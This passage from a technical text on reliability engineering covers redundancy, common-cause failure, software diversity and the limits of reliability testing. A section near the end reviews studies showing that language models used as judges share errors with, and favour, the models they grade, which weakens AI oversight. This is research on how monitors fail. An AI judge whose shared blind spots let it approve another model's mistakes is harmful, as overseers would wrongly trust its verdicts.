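TEPCO's early decision to lower the ground for Units 1 to 4 from its natural height of 30 to 35 metres to 10 metres exposed all these layers to the sea. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* gives the cost of pumping cooling water as the main reason, together with historical records that suggested no tsunami would reach that level. The regulator never required TEPCO to reassess the tsunami hazard.

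The evidence favours the flood as the cause of both emergency power failures at Unit 1, although a commission appointed by Japan's parliament disputed this. It argued that one of the two systems had failed a minute or two before the other, too early for the tsunami to be the cause. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority, drew on the plant's recorded data and an examination of the equipment. It concluded that water had short-circuited the switchgear and disconnected the generator, and that the equipment that failed first was also the easier to flood. If the earthquake had disabled the system that failed first, it would still have been a shared outside cause.

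The accident also shows the limits of independent assessment. Before 2011, TEPCO had calculated that higher tsunamis were possible but took no interim precautions, and the regulator at the time did not press it to act, according to a press account of the IAEA's findings reposted by ICSF, a fishworkers' organisation. NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report* describes a common belief among plant operators, unchallenged by regulators or government, that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident. The regulator was a separate organisation, but this helped little because it accepted the same assumption as the company it inspected.

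### One sensor for two layers

When analysts know what two layers share, they can include it in the calculation. Suppose the vessel's alarm and shutdown both read the same pressure sensor. If that sensor sticks at a low value, the operator hears no alarm and the shutdown does not act.

Because the sensor is shared, the usual rule is to give the alarm no credit, which affects the calculation in the same way as an operator who cannot respond in time. The demands that get past the other layers rise from 0.0002 to 0.002 a year, so the required PFD falls from 0.005 to 0.000001 / 0.002 = 0.0005, and the shutdown moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

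Removing the whole credit may seem harsh, since the operator could still help if the shutdown's valve stuck and the sensor worked. A fuller calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the sensor has a PFD of 0.002 and the rest of the shutdown has a PFD of 0.003. The total of 0.005 appears to meet the original requirement. But the alarm and the shutdown both fail whenever the sensor fails, and otherwise only when the shutdown and the operator fail separately:

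0.002 + 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0023

The vessel would then burst 0.002 × 0.0023 = 0.0000046 times a year, which is 4.6 times the tolerable frequency. Most of that comes from the sensor. The operator reduces the risk somewhat, but even a perfect operator could not bring the 0.0023 below the sensor's own 0.002. Giving the alarm a separate sensor would probably cost less than building a SIL 3 shutdown, provided that the two sensors do not freeze at the same time and the same technician does not set both wrongly.

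### The beta-factor model

Most shared causes are harder to identify than a shared sensor. The *beta-factor model* accounts for them collectively by assuming that a fixed fraction, β, of each channel's dangerous failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and that the remaining failures are independent.

Take a one-out-of-two system in which each channel has a PFD of 0.001 and β is 5 per cent.

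1. Shared causes disable both channels with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005.
2. Each channel fails from its own causes with probability 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095.
3. Both fail from their own causes with probability 0.00095² = 0.0000009.
4. The PFD of the pair is the sum of steps 1 and 3, or about 0.00005.

Multiplying the two PFDs would have given 0.000001, so the pair is some fifty times worse than the product. For two channels with PFD p, the general formula is

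PFD of the pair ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term nearly always dominates when the channels are reliable, so the result depends heavily on β, as the figures for p = 0.001 show.

| Shared fraction β | PFD of the pair | Times worse than the product | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 | Beyond SIL 4 |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 11 | SIL 4 |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 51 | SIL 4 |
| 10% | 0.00010 | 101 | SIL 3 |
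| 20% | 0.00020 | 201 | SIL 3 |

A second channel can reduce the PFD by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5 per cent. In this simple version of the model, a third channel lowers it very little further. To get a PFD well below 0.00005, the designer has to remove shared causes or make each channel more reliable.

The correction is smaller for less reliable channels. Assuming independence, the two shutdown valves with a yearly test had a PFD of 0.00023. A β of 5 per cent raises this only about fourfold, to about 0.00087, because valves this unreliable already fail together fairly often by chance.

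The pair is still far better than a single valve at 0.013. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) argue more generally, in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, that redundant components rarely fail independently, but that adding one usually makes a system less likely to fail.

### Estimating the shared fraction

Part 6 of IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β, in which an analyst scores the defences against shared failure and converts the total into a value of β. The draft of its next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has one score sheet for sensors and valves and another for logic units. It adds methods for channels on the same circuit board and for complex chips. All of these methods cover only hardware-related failures, so a low β is not evidence that the software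 or the specification is free of mistakes.

The scores require judgement, even on something as concrete as separation. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, the American and European authorities had identically worded rules on separating redundant wiring. Downer reports that the Europeans read "segregation" more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process. Analysts scoring the same plant can easily disagree in the same way.

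Field data would be better, but shared failures are rare. Suppose a company tests 200 pairs of the shutdown valves every year for ten years, and finds about 105 failed valves in those 2,000 pair tests. If β is really 5 per cent, it should find only two or three pairs that failed from a shared cause, and about one pair in which both valves failed by coincidence. Somebody has to decide whether each double failure had a shared cause. If the company attributes three pairs to shared causes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for β runs from about 1 to 17 per cent. For the channels with a PFD of 0.001, that range covers both SIL 4 and SIL 3.

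Ten years of tests also contain few extreme events. Suppose, with invented figures, that a power station loses its external supply once in ten years and has two generators that each fail on one demand in 50. With a β of 5 per cent, it loses all power about 0.00014 times a year. An earthquake that cuts the external supply and floods both generators once in 1,000 years would add 0.001 a year, seven times the original estimate. No plausible score sheet would have raised β enough to cover it.

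The β-factor model treats shared failures as a fixed fraction of all failures. If a company buys generators that fail half as often, the model also halves its estimate of failures from shared causes. Better generators may well have fewer shared manufacturing defects, but a flood would disable them just as easily. For floods, fires, earthquakes and loss of power, analysts should estimate how likely the event is and determine which layers would survive it. A β-factor is easier to justify for smaller shared causes, such as a bad batch of valves or a technician's repeated mistake.

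### Whether another layer can reduce safety

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many American experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, which also apply to many safety layers.

An added component can introduce a failure that defeats the whole system. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With a single engine, 10 per cent of flights end in disaster. A second engine lowers this to 2.8 per cent. With four engines, the chance that all of them stop is negligible, but more engines can explode, so the total rises to 3.9 per cent. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very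 different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines. Similarly, a guard added to a guard force could be working for the attackers and defeat the whole force.

People may also neglect a duty because they expect somebody else to perform it, which Sagan calls social shirking. Two inspectors who each rely on the other to look carefully may together find less than one inspector working alone.

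Finally, the added protection may encourage riskier operation. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets had problems, but each seal had a backup behind it. Downer suggests that confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch Challenger in 1986, when the seals failed and the crew died.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another's work but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

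| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: times 0.85 each | Bunn: times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A force of six guards is useless under Sagan's assumption about shirking but almost perfect under Bunn's, which is only slightly different. Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how much guards shirk. Bunn finds his assumption more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but that shows only what the people in charge of those sites believe.

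Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. An earlier version of the study found that infiltrators could make security worse as the guard force grew, and that shirking wasted effort and aggravated this effect. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left less margin against infiltrators. Because the model assumes Sagan's hypotheses, it can show what they imply but not how strong the mechanisms are in a real guard force.

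Yellman contends that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. The vessel's second shutdown valve supports his view. With a β of 5 per cent, it makes the function about fifteen times more reliable, so careless operation would have to make dangerous pressure rises about fifteen times more frequent to cancel the benefit. Relying on a backup can make the people who test the valves less careful, though it has no such effect on the valves themselves. A company that credits two human inspectors as independent layers therefore has a much weaker case.

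Sagan's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about how to add a layer. Engine casings can contain fragments so that one engine's failure does not destroy neighbouring engines. A larger guard force can allow two people to be present wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. A company that installs a second valve can keep its operating limits as strict as before. Bunn recommends using exercises with mock attackers to measure how the number of guards affects security. He recommends that people outside the guard force design these exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they themselves shirk.

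## Diverse designs and why they still fail together

A second channel of the same design contains every mistake in the first. The usual remedy is *diversity*, which means deliberately making the channels differ in principle, design, data or makers. This should make shared mistakes less likely, but each kind of diversity still leaves the channels with something in common.

| What differs | Example | What the channels may still share |
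|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | One reactor shutdown responds to temperature and the other to pressure. | The analysts' list of ways a reactor can overheat |
| Algorithm | Two programs estimate the same speed by different calculations. | A mistake in the specification |
| Team | Two firms write their programs without communicating. | Textbooks, training and common misconceptions |
| Tools | The programs use different languages, compilers and processors. | The algorithm |
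| Data | Two copies of one program receive slightly different inputs. | Every line of code |

Changing only the data can work well. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. They survived 82 per cent of the failures that software caused, because many faults act only when the machine is in a particular state. The benefit depends heavily on the fault. In a laboratory study, programs that had failed on one input were rerun with a slightly altered input, and they failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time.

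Some companies only keep the teams apart and rely on them to make different mistakes. Others *force* diversity by requiring each team to use a different language, test method or principle of operation.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists developed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and a voting mechanism selects the majority output. Some advocates expected the versions to fail independently, and concluded that each would need less testing than a program used alone.

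*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

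The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program that had been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

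For some pairs, the excess was far more than tenfold. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one California version failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have had about two in common, but they had 325.

Several shared failures came from the same gap in understanding. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer overlooked the 180-degree case. This caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, so a clearer specification would not have prevented the mistake.

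### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the students' programming casual and the testing inadequate, and thought a six-page specification gave programmers little room to differ. In a UCLA experiment with six versions in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance.

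Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were more reliable than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They said the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which made its versions more alike. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. This happened often enough in their experiment to puzzle them.

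The best evidence on this narrow question came from a NASA experiment in which four universities wrote 20 versions of another program, using a development method close to UCLA's. After 921,000 test inputs, the NASA team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the original 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not have prevented many of the correlated failures.

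The critics had a stronger case when they questioned the experiment's realism. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. More experience did not obviously help, though. The programmer with the most experience of this type of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would hold for other programs.

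In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) paired each Virginia version from the experiment with each California version. The average pair failed together on about 11 inputs in a million, which is 30 times the rate expected if the versions failed independently, but 64 times lower than the failure rate of the average single version. Popov and colleagues consider it a misreading to cite the experiment, as many people have, as proof that software diversity is useless.

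### Why separate teams fail on the same demands

The frost in the previous section made both shutdown functions more likely to fail. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) applies the same reasoning to software. Some demands are harder for programmers to handle correctly, so separately written versions are more likely to fail on the same demands.

The *difficulty* of a demand x, θ(x), is the probability that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. In use, demands arrive at random according to the operating profile, so the average PFD across versions is the mean difficulty, E[θ].

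Now take two teams that work entirely separately. On a given demand x, the probability that both versions fail is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the PFD of the pair, average this over all demands:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second equality follows from the definition of variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is the product of the two PFDs. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative.

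Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, and that each version fails on a hard demand with probability 0.1 and never fails on the others. Each version then has a PFD of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is a hundred times the 0.000001 that independence would give. Almost all of that 0.0001 comes from the variance in failure probability between hard demands and the others.

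If one version has failed, the demand must have been hard, so the other version fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

The same PFD for a single version is compatible with very different results for a pair:

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a version fails on one | PFD of one version | PFD of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
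| 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Adding a second version can make a system as reliable as multiplying the two failure probabilities suggests, or it can add nothing. Eckhardt and Lee prove that separately written versions fail independently only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult. Few real tasks meet this condition. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were strikingly similar.

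When 1 per cent of demands are hard, a pair of versions fails about as often as a pair in the beta-factor model with β at 10 per cent. A third version adds almost no reliability in the beta-factor model, but here it cuts the probability that all versions fail by another factor of ten, to 0.01 × 0.1³ = 0.00001.

Majority voting can even make failure more likely on the hardest demands. If six versions in ten fail on a demand, a single version has a 60 per cent chance of failing on it, but a vote among three has about a 65 per cent chance, because two wrong versions outvote a right one.

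Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, use a similar model to derive a limit on how often two versions fail together. They imagine a list of mistakes that a team might make, each with some probability of remaining in the finished program. If the most likely mistake remains with probability p, the average pair's probability of failure on demand is at most p times that of the average single version. If p is one in ten, adding a second version reduces the probability of failure at least tenfold on average. Better reviews and testing reduce p, but nobody knows its value for a real project.

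All these results are averages over programs that teams might have written, and a particular pair can be much better or much worse. For example, Littlewood and colleagues note that among three-version voting systems drawn from Knight and Leveson's 27 versions, the average system was about ten times better than the average version, but some systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

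### Making the difficulties different

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) drop this assumption. They suppose that one team uses method A and the other method B, each with its own difficulty, θA and θB. The PFD of the pair becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard under A tend to be hard under B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that this is also possible for hardware.

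Suppose that two shutdown programs protect the gas vessel. One measures pressure and is less reliable on slow rises, and the other measures gas flow and is less reliable on sudden surges. For each program, 1 per cent of demands are hard, and it fails on one in ten of those. If no demand is hard for both, the programs never fail together. If a tenth of one program's hard demands are also hard for the other, the PFD of the pair is 0.00001. The PFD equals that of two independent programs when the overlap is one hard demand in a hundred, and the covariance is negative only below that.

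Engineers almost never have the data to show that the overlap is so small. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for Knight and Leveson's programs and found it positive. They found a negative covariance in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but this case was contrived. The estimate also needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, while a real project has one from each. Engineers may know which mistakes a method tends to prevent, but they rarely know how often the remaining ones will cause failures in use.

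There is still a good argument for forcing diversity. Since (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, the average PFD of an A-and-B pair is no higher than the midpoint between the average PFDs of an A-only pair and a B-only pair. A company that cannot tell which method is better therefore loses nothing on average by using both. But if A is clearly better, the mixed pair can be worse than two versions made with A. In the vessel example, this happens when the flow program fails on more than one in ten of the demands that are hard for the pressure program.

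The argument also applies only where one working channel is enough. Littlewood and colleagues note that with two-out-of-three voting, three versions made by different methods can be less reliable than three made by the same method.

Safety channels that rely on different physical principles can also fail together. Temperature and pressure sensors are unlikely to fail physically for the same reason, but the programs that interpret their readings may both mishandle the same unusual accident. Littlewood and colleagues would require positive evidence before accepting a low correlation between design failures, even for channels like these.

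### The Airbus record

Airbus used this idea on the A310, where two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The programs ran on separate processors, which continuously compared their outputs. If the outputs kept disagreeing, the system disconnected, and the crew could fly and land safely without it. A wrong output was therefore dangerous mainly when both programs produced nearly the same one. Airbus later used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340.

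Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that these flight-control systems had by then flown a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure in any part that used diversity. They discuss an accident to an A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from readings of the angle at which the wing meets the air. That software had no diverse backup, so the accident is not evidence against diversity, but it shows that an aircraft with diverse programs can still depend on a single way of processing sensor readings.

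The record is good evidence that the aircraft's software was very reliable, but weak evidence that diversity was the reason. Airbus also tested and reviewed the programs extensively, and regulators did not rely on diversity when they certified the aircraft. Nobody knows how often one program alone would have failed. Versions sometimes disagreed in service, but a temporary hardware fault can cause a disagreement. The manufacturers described the software faults they found as non-threatening.

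Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777, though it used different types of processor. To keep software teams independent, it would have had to restrict their communication with the system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which diverse programs would share.

The laboratory experiments allow pairs to be compared with single versions, which the Airbus record does not. Their weakness is that the size of the improvement varies widely. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70 per cent of the failures, an improvement by a factor of a little over three. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairs improved on single versions by a factor of 64.

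It is not clear whether a new project should assume that pairs of versions keep the same failure rate relative to independence or relative to a single version, because no theory favours either assumption. Popov and colleagues imagine versions a hundred times more reliable than Knight and Leveson's. If pairs still failed 30 times as often as they would if their versions failed independently, the average pair would fail about once in a billion demands. If pairs were still 64 times more reliable than a single version, the average pair would fail about once in ten million demands.

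A company with two versions can therefore expect the pair to be more reliable than one version alone, but it cannot find the pair's PFD by multiplying the individual PFDs. It would have to measure the pair directly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can establish independence at the failure rates that aviation requires.

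### Shared errors in language models

Large language models (LLMs) are learned components whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of text. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and choose a different company's model as the judge in the hope that it will make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that hope on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both models got wrong.

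| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Average pair of models | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |

Differences in company and architecture reduced the overlap only slightly. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy that differ in both have a predicted overlap of about 40 per cent, still three times the rate for random guessing. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average have a predicted overlap of about 74 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for two average models.

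Models from different vendors are not necessarily different. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, and it made no clear difference whether two models came from the same company. But human judgements of résumés are subjective, so some of these deviations may not be errors.

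These overlaps weaken a judge because it errs on more of the same questions as the model and more often chooses the same wrong answer. Suppose that a model and its judge each answer 20 per cent of four-option questions wrongly, and that the judge approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of questions and would agree on a third of those, so the judge would approve about 7 per cent of the model's mistakes. If hard questions raised the share that both get wrong to 10 per cent, and the two chose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the judge would approve 30 per cent of the model's mistakes.

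The leaderboard figures measure only the second effect, how often two models agree when both are wrong. They do not measure how much more often than chance both models are wrong, which is the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

Kim and colleagues found that, as expected, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, most clearly those from the same company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges favor models similar to themselves, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the models' accuracy. It also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them with the strong models it grades.

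Two studies from 2026 provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two good forecasters both give an event a 70 per cent chance and it does not happen, they have the same error even though neither made a mistake. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the training data.

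*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines 46 difficult science questions from the GPQA test. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, and all four models tested were wrong on six of the questions. The sample is small, and one comparison with chance was not statistically significant.

Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how much models' errors overlap. Two models that both tend to choose option C when guessing will share wrong answers even if they have no misconception in common, and a baseline that assumes uniform random guessing doesn't account for this. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended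 on one small model. Little remained when Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every order.

Ali's result suggests that part of the overlap in models' errors on leaderboards may disappear in uses without lettered options. It does not show that models fail independently, because he did not measure whether some questions are hard for every model.

The effect of training data is the least certain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that overlapping training text is one reason for the shared errors, but the three models also have similar architectures and training from human feedback, and a comparison of three models cannot separate these causes. Kim and colleagues' main results do not include a separate estimate for training data. They advise anyone using a model as a judge to measure each model-judge pair's errors on questions with known answers.

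## How much reliability testing and experience can demonstrate

A program can have a very low PFD without anyone being able to show it. A company choosing a shutdown program can't tell such a program from a bad one that hasn't failed yet. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson compares such a program to a file from an unknown website, which nobody should call safe merely because it contains no virus.

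The most direct way to check a program's reliability is to run it many times and count its failures. The count predicts failures in service only if the tests resemble real demands. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) therefore defines *statistical testing* as testing with cases generated at random with the same probabilities as in actual use. For the gas vessel, slow pressure rises would have to make up the same share of the tests as of real demands.

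### Counting failure-free demands

If a program has a PFD of p and each demand is independent of the others, it handles n demands in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program with a PFD of 0.001 or more therefore has at most about a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,600 tests in a row. If a program passes them all, engineers claim with 99 per cent confidence that its PFD is below 0.001.

For a target p and a confidence C, the number of failure-free tests needed is

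n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The numerator of the last fraction is 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence and 3.0 for 95 per cent. For a function that acts continuously, hours replace demands.

| Claim | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| PFD below 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| PFD below 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
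| PFD below 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| Failure rate below one in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table from Part 7 of IEC 61508. The table gives the number of tests needed to reach the strict end of each band, so a SIL 2 program needs 4,600 failure-free demands at 99 per cent confidence. For SIL 1 functions in continuous use, the reproduced table has 460,000 hours at 99 per cent confidence but 3 million at 95 per cent. The first figure is presumably a misprint for 4.6 million.

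The vessel's shutdown needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, and demonstrating this at 99 per cent confidence takes 920 tests without a failure. Waiting for that many real pressure rises would take 4,600 years, but a computer could feed simulated ones to the logic unit within days. Nobody can shorten testing this way for a flight-control computer with a target of one failure in a billion hours. A single computer would have to run for about 525,000 years without a failure, and even 10,000 running at once would need more than fifty years.

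Even a program with a PFD of 0.0001, ten times better than the target of 0.001, has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 4,600 tests and so not passing. Failures also increase the amount of testing needed. Jackson says that a target of 0.001 requires about 5,000 tests if none fails, but that after ten bugs the program would need closer to 20,000 further tests without failure. Finding ten bugs is evidence that the program contains more, though many programmers feel more confident after finding them. Once engineers have repaired the program, they are testing a different one, and Daniels and Tudor would restart the count unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier results.

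The same test results can support a stronger claim about a program if the engineer accepts lower confidence in it. After 4,600 failure-free tests, an engineer can claim a PFD below 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence, below 0.0005 with 90 per cent, or below 0.0001 with only 37 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that if they rewrote their 1993 article, the main change would probably be more emphasis on confidence. They set no fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. They note, however, that people often cite the 1993 article for such a limit, for example a PFD of 0.0001.

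### What a perfect record predicts

The probability that a reliability claim is true depends on both the test results and what the engineer had reason to believe before the tests, so 99 per cent confidence in the claim does not mean a 99 per cent probability that it is true. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes's theorem, which combines earlier beliefs with new data, to predict how long a program that has never failed will keep working.

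Suppose the program has an unknown failure rate λ, and an observer with no prior knowledge gives every value of λ the same weight.

1. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours of testing with probability e^(−λt₀). After t₀ hours without failure, the observer scales down the weight of each λ by that factor, so high rates lose nearly all their weight.
2. A program with rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt).
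3. Averaging the second probability over the new weights gives the observer's prediction:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. An observer can give a program an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure only after seeing it run for a billion.

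Equal weights are a debatable way to represent ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no other reasonable choice would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Closing it requires a strong prior belief. In the simplest version of their model, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to the next failure is a million hours, but can test for only 1,000 hours, must start by believing that the median is 999,000 hours. The testing then adds almost nothing, and the claim depends on whatever justified the starting belief.

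### Removing faults one at a time

Most programs do fail in testing, and engineers repair them. *Reliability growth models* use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the repaired program is. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Testing time divided by that mean |
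|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |

Nearly nine times as much testing made the program only three times as reliable. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failure.

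In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used data from six programs in an earlier experiment to extrapolate such a model to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The shortest predicted time among the six was 45,000 years.

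These figures assume ten inputs a second, as in a flight-control computer. Systems that seldom act are much easier to test. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be about sixteen months. Butler and Finelli regard such cases as exceptions outside real-time control, but a standby shutdown function can be one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical by 2011. The main doubts then concern the test equipment, which may simulate demands badly or accept wrong answers.

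### Calculating reliability from the parts

Engineers calculate the reliability of a hardware system from measurements of its parts, as with the two shutdown valves. Butler and Finelli examined whether this shortcut works for a system that runs three versions of a program and takes a majority vote on their outputs.

The voting system fails when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Moderate testing of each version would then establish an extremely low failure rate for the system.

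Unless the versions fail independently, calculating the system's failure rate requires the probability that each pair of versions fails together. Any joint failure is also a system failure, so if the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must fail together at least that rarely. Measuring such a low rate directly takes as long as testing the whole system.

Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and calculate a rate of three system failures in 100 million hours, when the real rate is more than 300 times higher.

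A model that predicted joint failures from easily measured quantities would avoid the problem. But showing that the model holds for extremely reliable programs would take more testing than a single system needs. Butler and Finelli see no hope of finding a shortcut through experiments, though they do not claim to have proved that none exists.

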